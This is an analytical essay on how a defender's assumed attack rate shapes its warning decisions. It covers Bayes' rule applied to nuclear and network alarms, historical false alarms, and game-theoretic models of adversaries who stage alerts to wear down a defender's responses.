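# How an adversary can manipulate a defender's assumed rate of attack

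## How an assumed attack rate enters a warning decision

An attack warning system is a combination of sensors, analysts and procedures that alerts a defender to an attack that is coming or has already begun. Examples include the satellites and radars that the United States and Russia use to watch for each other's nuclear missiles, the army intelligence staffs that monitor land borders, and the security teams that monitor company computer networks. Every such system makes two kinds of mistake. It can raise an alarm when there is no attack, which is called a false alarm, or fail to raise one when there is, which is called a miss.

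Making a sensor more sensitive reduces misses but adds false alarms. American warning satellites detect the infrared signature of a burning rocket motor, but other things in the atmosphere and on the ground produce nearly the same one. In *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, US senators Hart and Goldwater (1980) called the balance between missing a launch and overloading the crews "a continuing problem". The crews met 78 times in 1979 to evaluate detections that might have threatened North America, and 69 times in the first half of 1980.

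Commanders set the balance differently for different purposes. A 2011 instruction of US Strategic Command, the headquarters responsible for American nuclear forces, allows extra false reports about short-range missiles in a war zone because troops there have so little time to react. For an attack on North America, it leaves "little room for error". But the instruction also states that no setting removes false reports altogether, as Hayes (2026) points out in *Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16*.

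Somebody has to interpret the alarm, and its meaning depends on how likely an attack was before the alarm went off, which the sensor cannot measure. This probability is called the prior, the base rate, or the assumed attack rate.

### Bayes' rule in odds form

The rule for combining a prior with a signal is Bayes' theorem, and it is simplest in odds. An event with probability $p$ has odds of $p/(1-p)$, so a probability of 20% is odds of one to four. Then

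$$\text{posterior odds} = \text{prior odds} \times \text{likelihood ratio}.$$

The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the signal is during an attack than when there is none. The posterior is the probability of attack after the defender takes the signal into account.

Jack Zlotnick, an analyst who took part in CIA experiments with Bayes' rule in 1967, explained the rule with poker chips in *A Theorem for Prediction*. One box has 60% red chips, another has 40%, and a gambler does not know which is on the table. The prior odds are even. A red chip is 0.6/0.4 = 1.5 times as likely to come from the mostly red box, so drawing one moves the odds to 3 to 2 in favor of that box. Each set of new odds serves as the prior for the next draw.

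Suppose a sensor alarms in 99% of attacks and in 0.01% of quiet hours. Its likelihood ratio is 0.99/0.0001 = 9,900. If the prior odds of an attack in any given hour are one in a million, which is a little under a 1% chance per year, then the posterior odds after an alarm are 9,900/1,000,000, or about 0.0099. Even with a likelihood ratio this high, there is only about a 1% chance that the attack is real.

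In a million hours, or about 114 years, the defender should expect one attack, which the sensor will almost certainly catch, and 100 false alarms. *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure* (2025), a mathematical analysis of systems that flag suspects in large populations, calls this the "base-rate trap", in which confidence in a flag starts to fail once the expected number of false flags is comparable to the number of real targets caught, and collapses when it is much larger.

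A perfect detection rate would barely help here, since it would raise the likelihood ratio only from 9,900 to 10,000. Cutting false alarms tenfold would raise the posterior to about 9%. A prior ten times higher would have the same effect, because the posterior odds are the prior odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio. An opponent can influence the prior without touching the sensor.

A second sensor also helps if its errors have different causes, which is why the American system pairs infrared satellites with ground radars. If both sensors have the characteristics above and err independently, two alarms multiply the prior odds by 9,900 twice, raising them from one in a million to 98 to 1 in favour of attack. If the satellite raises an alarm but the radar shows nothing when it should have detected the missiles by then, the odds of attack fall about a hundredfold, to about one in ten thousand.

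### When to act on an alarm

A posterior is not yet a decision. Let $C$ be the cost of responding to a false alarm and $B$ the loss that responding to a real attack avoids. With probability of attack $p$, responding brings an expected benefit of $pB$ at an expected cost of $(1-p)C$. It is worth doing when the benefit is larger, which rearranges to

$$\frac{p}{1-p} > \frac{C}{B}.$$

The defender should act when the posterior odds of an attack exceed the response threshold, which is the loss from responding to a false alarm divided by the loss avoided by responding to a real attack.

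Each possible response has its own threshold. Ordering bomber crews to start their engines does little harm and might save the aircraft, so if $B$ is a thousand times $C$, a 1% chance that the alarm is real is ample reason to do it. Launching missiles on a false alarm starts a nuclear war. If the alarm is real, launching does not prevent the attack, but it saves missiles that would otherwise be destroyed in their silos, and perhaps the ability to retaliate in a coordinated way. If a mistaken launch is ten times worse than the loss avoided, the defender needs odds of ten to one, or 91% confidence, that the attack is real.

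The false alarm of 3 June 1980 fits this pattern. At Strategic Air Command, which ran the bombers and land-based missiles, a faulty computer chip caused a display to show submarine-launched missiles heading for the United States. The duty controller sent the alert crews to their aircraft to start engines, and an airborne command post in the Pacific took off. The response went no further. Hart and Goldwater note that a missile attack conference, the step that brings in the president, had never taken place.

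Solved for the evidence, the same inequality requires the likelihood ratio to exceed $C/B$ divided by the prior odds. Standley, Nuño and Sharpe, in *Minimization of Attack Risk with Bayesian Detection Criteria*, derive a test of this form for attack warning by comparing the expected losses of action and inaction. With equal costs and a one-in-a-million prior, the defender needs a signal about a million times more likely under attack than under peace. A defender with a low enough prior will therefore fail to act even on strong evidence of an attack.

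The rule becomes more complicated because a defender can also wait for more signals. Blum and Paté-Cornell (2016), in *Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises*, model this choice and apply the model to the days before Pearl Harbor. In their model, an alert that arrives too late for the response plan counts as a failure, just as sending no alert does. They find that the probabilities of the various possible attacks in December 1941 were fairly low, but the consequences were so large that this kind of reasoning could still have given commanders useful warning. American analysts also misread the Japanese fleet's radio silence, which was a signal.

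### Where the prior comes from

In some fields, analysts write down the prior. *From Reconnaissance to Response* (2026), a model of attacks on company networks, starts from a 2% probability that an intruder is active on any given day. A day without alerts lowers that probability to 0.21%. With the same error rates, a single alert raises it from 2% to about 38%.

Nuclear warning has no equivalent number. Standley and colleagues try to compute one from two centuries of war records. They combine the rate of wars between states, about one every two years, with the share in which countries now in NATO took part and the share in which states were on the defensive. This gives an 8.8% chance each year that somebody attacks NATO. They call this part of their work simplistic, and it is, because most of the wars counted predate nuclear weapons and the rate of border wars is a poor guide to the rate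 of missile strikes.

In practice the prior enters the decision by less formal routes. The most official is strategic intelligence, meaning reports about an adversary's intentions and preparations rather than sensor data about missiles in flight. The best account of its role at NORAD, the US-Canadian command that assesses missile warnings, comes from Bruce Blair, a former Minuteman launch officer who, according to the National Security Archive (2019), became the most persistent and best-informed critic of launching on warning. *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War* (Barrett, Baum and Hostetler, 2013) relies on his account to estimate the chance of a war by mistake, and quotes it in its *Appendix and Supplement*. Blair wrote that in the late Cold War NORAD "in effect assigned equal weight" to infrared satellites, ground radars and strategic intelligence, and that positive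 indications from any two of the three justified a high-confidence assessment. He worried that a tense period could produce a positive indication from strategic intelligence and a faulty sensor could produce the second.

Barrett and colleagues describe a high intelligence estimate as "somewhat similar" to a Bayesian prior. The similarity is loose, because a prior in Bayes' rule can take any value, whereas intelligence in NORAD's formula was a vote that counted either as much as a radar or not at all. Counting as much as a radar means a factor of 9,900 in the worked example, which would be right only if intelligence warnings were as rare in quiet times as radar false alarms. They are probably much more common. The heightened nuclear alert during the Cuban missile crisis alone lasted thirty days, or 0.16% of half a century. If such an alert can stand in for a positive vote, that is sixteen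 times the false alarm rate of the example's imaginary sensor.

The people present can also take the political situation into account without a formula. According to Wright (2015), in *The Moon and Nuclear War*, a new radar at Thule in Greenland reported a massive Soviet missile attack with 99.9% certainty on 5 October 1960. The radar had detected the rising moon. In a popular retelling, Today I Found Out's *That Time the Moon Nearly Started WWIII*, the NORAD officer Slemon asked where the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev was. Khrushchev was at the United Nations in New York, and Slemon reasoned that Moscow was unlikely to bomb its own leader. The anecdote deserves some caution because accounts of that day differ, and Wright mentions versions with calm officers and versions with something like panic. The reasoning is sound, though. If "99.9%" meant that the radar gave such a signal in only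 one quiet period out of a thousand, then with a one-in-a-million prior the chance of a real attack was about one in a thousand, even without considering Khrushchev's location.

Crews bring their own expectations, and some of these concern the sensors rather than the prior probability of attack. Chatham House's *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* (2025) recounts that Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who judged a satellite warning false in 1983, knew that the system was new and relatively untested. Knowing this raises the expected false alarm rate, which lowers the likelihood ratio. The American crews of June 1980 similarly noticed that the sensors themselves had detected nothing, that the displays at different command posts disagreed, and that the missile counts followed no pattern expected from a launch. Hart and Goldwater were satisfied with the outcome but wondered whether the same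 controllers could have handled a real attack that came after a stretch of erroneous data.

People tend to mix their prior belief about an event with their judgment of the evidence for it. Zlotnick's *Bayes' Theorem for Intelligence Analysis* gives the example of Cuban refugees who reported missiles near Havana in 1962. An analyst who thought the Soviet Union would never do anything so foolish would also rate the refugees as unreliable, and Zlotnick observes that their reports then fail to change the analyst's estimate as they should. This counts the prior twice, once directly and once as a discount on the evidence.

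People also revise their starting estimates too slowly. In University of Michigan experiments that Zlotnick describes, subjects read a scenario and judged how strongly each event pointed to war. When those judgments implied odds of 19 to 1 for war, subjects typically said 2 to 1. They were less cautious about peace, giving odds of about 6 to 1 when the evidence implied 19 to 1.

When evidence is scarce, the starting estimate largely determines the conclusion, even if the arithmetic is flawless. The CIA tested this by replaying the months before the Cuban missile crisis. In January 1962, the analysts put the odds at ten to one against the Soviet Union's sending strategic missiles to Cuba. The evidence moved the odds to three to one against by mid-September and to even by the first week of October. Nine months of intelligence had therefore shifted the odds by a factor of ten. An analyst who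 started at a hundred to one against and read every report the same way would still have ended at ten to one against, when the missiles were already in Cuba.

In *Bayesian Updating of the Probability of Nuclear Attack*, Elisabeth Paté-Cornell, a risk analyst at Stanford, writes that the figures for such a starting point may be "fuzzy" because the base of evidence may be small. A decision maker then has to deal with uncertainty about the probabilities themselves as well as about the attack. Nobody has ever launched a nuclear missile at the United States, and some decades without an attack are compatible with a rate of one a century or one every hundred thousand years. Barrett and colleagues had a similar problem when they needed the probability that leaders would launch on a false warning in a crisis. With no applicable case in the record, they treated every value from 0 to 1 as equally likely.

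This uncertainty about the prior changes decisions. Suppose the defender thinks the prior is either one in a million or one in ten thousand, and cannot say which is more plausible. The average is about fifty in a million, nearly all of it due to the higher figure. An alarm that would mean a 1% chance of attack under the lower prior means about a one in three chance under the average. An opponent can therefore move the posterior a long way by making the higher figure a little more or less believable.

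An opponent can manipulate the defender's assumed attack rate in three ways. With staged alerts, it repeatedly makes what look like preparations for an attack and then does not attack, until the defender stops expecting an attack to follow. (Strictly speaking, this lowers the likelihood ratio of the preparations, but the result is a lower prior for whatever report comes after them.) With feigned calm, it makes an attack it has planned look unlikely, so the real signals have to overcome a prior that is too low. With a feigned crisis, it makes an attack look likely while planning none, so a weak or mistaken alarm that the defender would have dismissed a week earlier is now enough to cross the response threshold.

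## Why the attack rate depends on the defender's own rule

An opponent can watch how the defender responds to alarms and plan accordingly, so the probability of attack depends on the defender's rule for answering alarms even if the opponent stages no alerts and feigns no crisis. Earthquakes, by contrast, strike a city equally often whether or not its buildings are reinforced, so a seismologist can estimate their rate from the historical record and an engineer can act on that estimate without changing the rate. An attack rate that responds to the defender's rule is called an endogenous prior, and the historical record is a much worse guide to it.

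Tsebelis (1989), in *The Abuse of Probability in Political Analysis*, contrasted deciding whether to go out without an umbrella, which is a decision about the weather, with deciding whether to speed when the police might be patrolling, which is a game because the police also think about what drivers will do. He used the term "Robinson Crusoe fallacy" for the mistake of treating the second problem like the first.

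### The dispute over terrorism probabilities

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the US Department of Homeland Security began to assess terrorist threats with probabilistic risk assessment, a method that engineers had developed for reactor accidents. For terrorism, analysts multiply the probability of an attack by the probability that it succeeds and by the damage if it does. Experts estimate the probability of an attack, for example by comparing how difficult various attacks would be. In 2010 Barry Ezell and four co-authors defended the method, seeing "no fundamental difference" between assigning probabilities to terrorism and to natural or engineered hazards, since every probability is conditional on what the analyst currently knows.

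Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, replied with examples in which the estimate changes the attack. Suppose experts rank five possible attacks by likelihood and a terrorist group learns the ranking. The group avoids the top two, because the defender may have prepared for them, and the bottom two, because they may be too unlikely to work. It carries out the third, so the attacks the experts ranked as most likely now have a probability of zero. A group that is unsure what would work might instead attempt whatever the experts think most likely to succeed. A random ranking would then have predicted the attack just as well, because the group would have followed that ranking too.

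Keeping the estimates secret does not solve the problem, because the attacker can learn things the defender does not know. In Brown and Cox's main example, both sides know that attack A would succeed with probability 30% and attack B with probability 60%. Without defenses, a successful attack kills a million people. The defender can concentrate on one attack, which cuts the deaths from it to 100,000, or split its budget, which cuts the deaths from either to 200,000. Splitting the budget is better if the attacker can find out beforehand whether B would work, even though B's higher probability of success seems to favor concentrating on B. The attacker then uses B if it would work, which has a probability of 60%, and otherwise tries A. Concentrating on B saves an expected 540,000 lives, and splitting the budget saves 576,000.

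The probability of attack A in this example is 0%, 30% or 40%, depending on which of the two plans the attacker can research. The defender can have perfectly accurate estimates of success and still not know which figure is right. Brown and Cox therefore recommend choosing defenses that limit the worst expected loss over the whole range. In a related result, Golany, Kaplan and colleagues (2009) concluded in *Nature plays with dice* that a defender protecting many sites against chance events should concentrate resources where they have the most effect. Against an opponent, the defender should instead spread resources to reduce the damage at the most vulnerable sites.

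Records of past attacks can mislead too. Brown and Cox imagine a record in which 46% of type A attacks succeeded but only 11% of type B attacks did, so the defender seems to need more protection against A. The attackers know, but the record doesn't show, that elite teams carried out most of the A attacks and novices nearly all of the B attacks. Elite teams succeeded in 50% of A attacks and 91% of B attacks, and novices in 5% and 10%. If the defender strengthens its protection against A, both groups move to B, where each succeeds about twice as often.

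According to Brown and Cox, Ezell and Collins (2011) objected in *Letter to the Editor* that Brown and Cox had only repackaged limitations that Ezell's group had already identified. Brown and Cox (2011) answered in *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful* that attackers often know things the defender does not, and that nobody can produce valid probabilities for the attackers' actions without that knowledge.

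This last claim seems too strong to me as a general rule because, in their own example, the probabilities follow once the defender knows what the attacker can research. Ezell's group is right that a defender can hold a probability about an opponent's choice just as it can about an earthquake, but it is a mistake to keep that probability fixed while changing the defenses. Van Binsbergen and Marx (2007), in *Exploring Relations Between Decision Analysis and Game Theory*, prove that an ordinary decision tree gives the same answer as game theory when one side moves first and the other has a single best reply to each move. For this to hold, the probabilities in the tree must describe the opponent's best reply to each option, so the defender needs a separate attack probability for every rule it might adopt.

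### The alarm game

A small game shows how the attack rate and the defender's rule determine each other. In each period, an attacker either attacks or does not. A detector raises an alarm in a share $d$ of periods with an attack and a share $f$ of periods without one. The defender responds to a share $r$ of alarms, chosen at random, and never responds without an alarm. A needless response loses the defender $C$. Responding to a real attack saves $L$, which corresponds to $B$ in the response threshold $C/B$. The attacker gains $G$ if an attack gets no response, loses $P$ if it gets one, and gets nothing by not attacking.

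Consider the attacker first. The defender answers an attack only if the detector alarms and the defender acts on the alarm, which happens with probability $dr$. The expected payoff from attacking is therefore

$$(1-dr)G - drP = G - dr(G+P),$$

which is zero when

$$r = \frac{G}{d(G+P)}.$$

Attacking benefits the adversary in every period if the defender answers a smaller share of alarms than this, and in no period if the defender answers a larger share.

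Now the defender. Let $a$ be the probability of attack in a period. By Bayes' rule, the posterior odds at an alarm are $a/(1-a)$ times the likelihood ratio $d/f$, and answering is worthwhile when they exceed $C/L$. The defender is indifferent when

$$\frac{a}{1-a} = \frac{f}{d}\cdot\frac{C}{L}.$$

The two conditions have to hold together. If answering every alarm deterred all attacks, every response would be wasted, and the defender would do better to ignore alarms. If the defender ignored every alarm, the opponent would attack constantly, and the defender would do better to answer. In the only equilibrium, where neither side can do better by changing only its own strategy, the defender answers some alarms and the opponent attacks in some periods.

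Take $d = 0.9$, $f = 0.01$, $C = 1$, $L = 99$, $G = 1$ and $P = 9$. The defender responds to $1/(0.9 \times 10)$, or about 11%, of alarms. The attack odds are $(0.01/0.9)(1/99)$, or about 0.011%. In 10,000 periods there are about 100 false alarms and one attack that sets off the detector, so about 1% of alarms are real. The defender responds to one attack in ten. Over ten attacks, the attacker gains 1 nine times and loses 9 once, and so breaks even.

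Suppose the defender now buys a sensor with half the false alarm rate. If the threat were an earthquake, this would roughly double the posterior at each alarm. With an adversary, the attack rate also halves, to about 0.0056%, so the posterior stays at 1%. The crew sees half as many alarms, and the same small proportion of them are real. The sensor is worth having because there are fewer attacks, but the proportion of alarms that are real doesn't show this improvement.

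The table changes one number at a time from the starting values.

| Change | Alarms answered | Attack rate | Posterior at an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11.1% | 0.0112% | 1% |
| False alarm rate $f$ halved | 11.1% | 0.0056% | 1% |
| Detection rate $d$ raised to 0.99 | 10.1% | 0.0102% | 1% |
| Cost of a needless response $C$ halved | 11.1% | 0.0056% | 0.5% |
| Loss avoided $L$ multiplied by ten | 11.1% | 0.0011% | 0.1% |
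| Attacker's penalty $P$ doubled | 5.8% | 0.0112% | 1% |
| Attacker's gain $G$ doubled | 20.2% | 0.0112% | 1% |

The last two rows are counterintuitive. Doubling the penalty for a failed attack lets the defender answer fewer alarms but leaves the attack rate unchanged. This is Tsebelis's main result: when neither side can settle on one fixed action, a change in one side's payoffs alters the other side's behavior. In the row for $L$, when attacks become ten times as damaging, they become a tenth as frequent, so the expected loss from them stays about the same.

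The equilibrium attack rate depends on the detector's error rates and the defender's payoffs, not on the number of attacks last year. A defender that treats past frequency as a fixed prior makes its estimate wrong by acting on it. If it takes the attack rate to be 0.005%, the posterior odds at an alarm are 0.0045, which is below the threshold of 1/99, so it ignores every alarm and the opponent attacks in every period. If it takes the rate to be 0.02%, it responds to every alarm and the attacks stop.

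The first error is more dangerous, and a defender with a good record is more likely to make it. If a defender has answered every alarm for decades and seen no attack, its record shows only how often the opponent attacks a defender that answers every alarm. The defender might still conclude that attacks are very rare and that it can relax its rule. Standley and colleagues computed a prior for NATO from two centuries of wars, and those data have the same defect because each war began against the defenses of its day.

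### Inspection games

Game theorists have studied problems of this kind since the 1960s, when they worked on verifying arms control agreements. *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) traces the field from there to auditing and environmental surveillance. In the textbook version, which van Binsbergen and Marx solve, a firm pays a worker a wage $w$ unless it catches the worker shirking. The worker values avoiding work at $g$, and an inspection costs the firm $h$. In equilibrium the firm inspects with probability $g/w$ and the worker shirks with probability $h/w$. Shirking therefore rises with the cost of inspection, while the worker's dislike of work affects only the amount of inspection.

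An inspector who examines a noisy measurement must choose between two hypotheses, that the other side is behaving or that it is not. Rothenstein and Zamir (2002), in *Imperfect Inspection Games Over Time*, point out that these hypotheses are not states of nature, as they would be in a standard statistical test, because the inspected party chooses which of them is true.

The closest match to the alarm game is a model from computer security. *Assessing the Value of Detective Control in IT Security* (Cavusoglu, Mishra and Raghunathan, 2002) models a firm whose software flags suspicious users and whose staff then decide whether to examine the logs by hand. The equilibrium has the same form as the one above, except that $L$ is the damage an examination is expected to undo, minus the cost of the examination.

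They also find a case in which the detector does harm. The alarm game assumes that $d$ is greater than $G/(G+P)$, so that answering every alarm is enough to deter an attacker. Suppose instead that $d$ is 0.6 and an attacker breaks even when the defender catches 80% of attacks. The defender then has to examine some periods without an alarm too, which is worthwhile only if attacks are common enough. Because an attack is less likely when there is no alarm, attacks have to be more common overall than they would be with no detector. With $f = 0.01$ and $C/L = 1/99$, the detector raises the attack rate from 1% to about 2.4%. Cavusoglu and colleagues conclude that some firms are better off without detection software.

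In all these games the opponent decides whether to attack, and it may also be able to choose what an attack looks like. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Adversarial Classification*, by Dritsoula, Loiseau and Musacchio, studies a defender who must tell attackers from ordinary users by their behavior. The share of attackers, $p$, is set outside the game, and each attacker picks a pattern of behavior, such as the number of connections to open. A defender who knows what attackers want will find more profitable patterns more suspicious.

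In equilibrium the attackers copy ordinary users, but only among the most profitable patterns. Wherever the defender sometimes flags a pattern and sometimes lets it pass, attackers use it in proportion to how often ordinary users do, and the factor of proportion is

$$\frac{1-p}{p}\cdot\frac{c_{fa}}{c_d},$$

where $c_{fa}$ is the cost of a false alarm and $c_d$ the gain from a detection. If 1% of users are attackers and a detection is worth twenty false alarms, the factor is about 5. That factor is the likelihood ratio of the pattern. Multiplying it by the prior odds $p/(1-p)$ gives posterior odds of $c_{fa}/c_d$, or one in twenty, which is the defender's response threshold. In the alarm game the sensor's error rates were fixed and the prior adjusted until the posterior reached the threshold. Here the prior is fixed and the likelihood ratio adjusts, with the same result.

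The defender in this model also has to randomize. Dritsoula and colleagues show that it can do so by varying a single threshold on how profitable the observed behavior would be to an attacker. This is more realistic than a duty officer deciding each alarm at random, since a commander who is sometimes stricter and sometimes more lenient, for reasons the opponent cannot see, has the same effect as a random threshold.

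### How far the assumptions hold

The alarm game assumes that both sides know each other's payoffs, but a defender rarely knows the attacker's. *Configuration of Intrusion Detection Systems* (Cavusoglu and Raghunathan, 2003) compares two ways a firm can set its detection software: using game theory or assuming a fixed attack probability. Game theory costs less under most circumstances, because the fixed probability often leads to settings that are too strict or too loose. But game theory requires estimates of what attackers gain and lose, which are hard to get. An attack probability is easier to estimate, and when the two methods recommend similar settings, using the fixed probability does as well or better.

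Adversarial risk analysis falls between the two. Rios and Rios Insua, in *Adversarial Risk Analysis for Counterterrorism Modeling*, reject the assumption that terrorists and governments know each other's objectives and beliefs, since both try to conceal them, but still assume that the attacker chooses whatever looks best to it. The defender assigns probabilities to the attacker's possible payoffs and beliefs, then works out the attacker's best choice in each case. The probability of an attack is the total probability of the cases in which attacking is the best choice.

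In the alarm game, the defender might reason as follows. It knows the attacker's payoffs but not what share of alarms the attacker expects it to answer, and considers every value from 5% to 25% equally likely. The attacker attacks if it expects a share below 11.1%, so the defender puts the probability of an attack at about 31% and answers every alarm. But the attacker may have foreseen this, in which case it would have expected a higher share and would not have attacked.

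Rios and Rios Insua deal with this regress by modeling the opponent's view of the defender, then the defender's view as the opponent imagines it, and so on until the defender has no more information to add. At that level they use a deliberately vague distribution and test whether the conclusion depends on it. In their example of air marshals on American flights, the defender models how one class of terrorist would analyze the defender's problem. For a second class, about which it knows less, it simply assigns a belief. In the alarm game, a range of 10% to 25% instead of 5% to 25% would lower the attack probability from 31% to 7%. The defender should answer every alarm in both cases, so the vagueness doesn't affect the decision there.

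The next assumption is that the opponent calculates correctly. The equilibrium is fragile here, because each side is indifferent between its options and has no reason to keep to the exact proportions. Paté-Cornell and Guikema have suggested a model in which the probability of each attack is proportional to how attractive it looks to the attacker. Rios and Rios Insua object that a rational attacker would simply pick the best option. That is true, but an opponent made up of several factions with imperfect information might behave more like the proportional model. If so, a heavier penalty would reduce the number of attacks, contrary to Tsebelis's result. The attack rate would still depend on the defender's rule, as it does with any opponent that finds an undefended target more attractive than a defended one.

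In *Balancing Terrorism and Natural Disasters*, Zhuang and Bier (2007) let the attacker choose a level of effort, not just whether to attack. Stronger defenses can then lead the attacker to give up because attacking has become less worthwhile, or to put in more effort to make up for the attack's lower chance of success. Zhuang and Bier recognize that their assumption of common knowledge is limiting, but do not expect that relaxing it within reason would change the results substantially.

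The model's weakest assumption is that the game is played only once. In Bianco, Ordeshook and Tsebelis (1990), Bianco argued that it should be a repeated game. When the game repeats, each side can learn from the other's past moves and has a reason to influence what the other learns. If the defender tends to answer fewer alarms after a run of false ones, the opponent can cause false alarms on purpose.

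Timing matters even within one round. Rothenstein and Zamir study a plant that may start polluting at any time during a fixed period and an inspector who can visit once, unannounced. If inspections are perfect, the plant starts polluting immediately with probability 37%, and the inspector comes at a random moment within the first 63% of the period. If the inspector can also raise false alarms, the plant learns from a false alarm that the visit is over and starts polluting at once.

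The attack rate also depends on who moves first. If the defender in the alarm game could credibly commit to answering slightly more than 11% of alarms, it would deter every attack. Similarly, in *Recursive inspection games* (Von Stengel, 2016), an inspector who commits first keeps the other side acting legally as long as inspections remain.

### When a prior from outside is still right

Some attacks do not depend on the defender's rule for responding to alarms. A missile might launch because of a technical fault, or a crew might fire without authorization. The past frequency of such events is a legitimate guide to their future rate, although a poor one when there have been few or none.

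A firmly deterred opponent is a similar case, and the nuclear opponent seems to be one. With the earlier sensor, which sounds an alarm in 99% of attacks and 0.01% of quiet hours, and the launch threshold of ten to one, the alarm game would predict attack odds of $(0.0001/0.99) \times 10$, or about one in a thousand per hour. That is nearly nine nuclear attacks a year. There have been none, probably because $G$ is negative. Submarines at sea can retaliate even if nobody answers the alarm, so an attacker would not gain from a first strike whatever the defender does about its warnings. The rate of deliberate attack by such an opponent stays near zero over a wide range of rules, so the defender can treat it as given.

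The strength of deterrence can change, though. A government that expects to be attacked within hours may conclude that striking first is the less terrible option. The defender therefore needs its intelligence staff to estimate how likely it is that the opponent's payoff from attacking has turned positive. Once it has, the attack rate again depends on the defender's rule.

Let $e$ be the probability of an accidental or unauthorized attack in a period and $a$ that of a deliberate one. If both kinds look the same to the detector and do the same damage, the prior is $a + e$, but $a$ falls as $e$ rises. In the worked example, the defender is indifferent when the total is 0.0112%. If accidents contribute 0.005%, deliberate attacks contribute the remaining 0.0062%. If accidents contribute 0.02%, they are enough by themselves to make the defender answer every alarm, and deliberate attacks stop. Adding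 $e$ to the equilibrium rate of the original game would therefore overstate the prior.

Usually the two kinds do not look the same or call for the same response. If the detector alarms in a share $d_e$ of accidental attacks, and responding to one saves $L_e$, then answering an alarm is worthwhile when

$$a\,d\,L + e\,d_e L_e > (1-a-e)\,f\,C.$$

For sheltering people or getting bombers into the air, $L_e$ is positive, so the risk of accidents is a further reason to respond. For launching missiles it is probably negative, because an accidental launch might involve a single missile, and answering it with a full strike would start a war. If so, a high estimate of the risk of accidental launch makes an alarm more likely to be real but weakens the argument for launching in response.

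## Staging alerts until the defender stops responding

An army that moves tanks to a border may invade or withdraw, and the defender has to decide whether to respond before it knows which. If the defender calls up reserves and no attack comes, it has spent money, tired its crews and seen one more example of preparations that led to nothing. An opponent who stages alerts creates such examples on purpose. Egypt's exercises before the war of October 1973 are the best-known case.

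Each staged alert also helps the opponent directly. *Terrorist Feint*, a Washington Examiner commentary on bogus threats against American tunnels and subways, points out that a false threat shows plotters a city's defenses at their most vigilant. An opponent might therefore stage alerts before it has decided whether to attack.

### Counting quiet mobilizations

Suppose a defender starts out believing that a mobilization on its border has a 10% chance of ending in an attack. It holds this belief as firmly as if it had seen ten mobilizations, one of which ended in war. A response costs it 1 unit and being ready for a real attack saves 19, so its response threshold is odds of 1 to 19, or a probability of 5%. The opponent then mobilizes again and again without attacking. After $n$ quiet mobilizations the defender counts one attack in $10+n$ cases, and its estimate for the next one is

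$$\frac{1}{10+n}.$$

Bayes' theorem gives the same formula if the defender thinks every mobilization has the same unknown chance of ending in an attack and describes its uncertainty about that chance with a beta(1, 9) distribution.

After five quiet mobilizations the estimate is 6.7%. After ten it is exactly 5%, so the defender still responds to the eleventh. When the eleventh is also quiet, the estimate drops to 1/21, or 4.8%. The defender then ignores the twelfth mobilization, which is the attack. The defender has already lost 11 units on needless responses, and now loses the 19 that a response would have saved. If it had ignored every mobilization, it would have lost only the 19.

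More generally, if the defender starts with an estimate $p$ that carries the weight of $m$ cases and has a threshold $t$ for responding, the opponent needs more than $m(p/t-1)$ quiet drills before the defender stops responding. If the estimate carried the weight of a hundred cases instead of ten, the defender would keep responding through a hundred drills, but with the weight of a single case, two drills would be enough to stop it. This is a problem for nuclear warning, where the starting estimate rests on very little evidence. A defender is harder to wear down when responding is less of a burden. If the burden were small enough to put the threshold at 1%, the defender in the example would keep responding through 90 quiet drills.

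The lower estimate also makes later evidence less convincing. Suppose an agent reports that the latest mobilization is real, and such a report is ten times as likely before an attack as before a drill. From a prior of 10%, the report raises the probability of attack to 53%. After eleven quiet mobilizations, the same report raises it only to 33%. A government that orders full mobilization when the probability reaches 50% would have acted on the report at the start of the sequence but not at the end.

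### What a quiet drill is evidence of

The counting rule would be right if each mobilization were like the roll of a die. In a chapter of *Cry Wolf* (1984), Shlomo Breznitz, an Israeli psychologist who did the classic experiments on false alarms, distinguished "naive" from "cynical" dangers. A hurricane is naive because people's reactions to the last forecast don't affect it, but an enemy can be cynical and take those reactions into account. A defender who uses the counting rule treats a cynical danger as a naive one, which is Tsebelis's Robinson Crusoe fallacy again.

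To do better, the defender has to ask how likely a quiet drill is under each intention the opponent might have. The defender should expect eleven quiet drills from a harmless opponent that exercises its army a lot, and also from one that plans to attack once the defender has stopped responding. The likelihood ratio of a quiet drill is then 1, so belief in hostile intent should not change. If it started at 10%, it is still 10% after the eleventh drill. A hostile opponent that has kept the same count would attack on the twelfth, so the twelfth has a 10% chance of being real, twice the response threshold.

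A hostile opponent might instead hide its attack at random among $N$ drills. Given hostile intent, the chance that the next drill is real is $1/N$ at first and $1/(N-n)$ after $n$ quiet ones. Quiet drills do count somewhat against hostile intent in this case, because a hostile opponent might already have attacked. If the defender begins with a probability $h$ of hostile intent, the chance that the next drill is real is

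$$\frac{h/N}{1-hn/N}=\frac{h}{N-hn}.$$

The numerator is the chance that the attack falls on that drill, and the denominator is the chance that the first $n$ drills stay quiet. The result rises with every quiet drill. The table compares it with the counting estimate, assuming twelve drills and an even chance of hostile intent.

| Quiet drills so far | Counting estimate | Next drill is real, given hostile intent | Next drill is real, overall |
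|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.0% | 8.3% | 4.2% |
| 4 | 7.1% | 12.5% | 5.0% |
| 8 | 5.6% | 25% | 6.3% |
| 10 | 5.0% | 50% | 7.1% |
| 11 | 4.8% | 100% | 7.7% |

With a 5% threshold, the defender should ignore the first four drills and respond to the rest. The counting defender responds to the first eleven and ignores the last. By the last drill, belief in hostile intent has fallen from 50% to 7.7%, but an opponent that is still hostile has only that drill left in which to attack.

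This depends on the assumption that the drills will end. If a hostile opponent instead attacks with probability 1/12 at every drill, with no last one, the overall chance of an attack falls from 4.2% to 2.3% after eleven quiet drills, so the counting rule at least moves the estimate in the right direction. A defender who cannot tell which plan it faces has little reason to move its estimate far either way.

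The opponent can also react to the corrected rule. If it knows that the defender ignores the first four drills, it attacks during those four. So the defender needs a rule that still works when the opponent anticipates it, as in the alarm game of the previous section.

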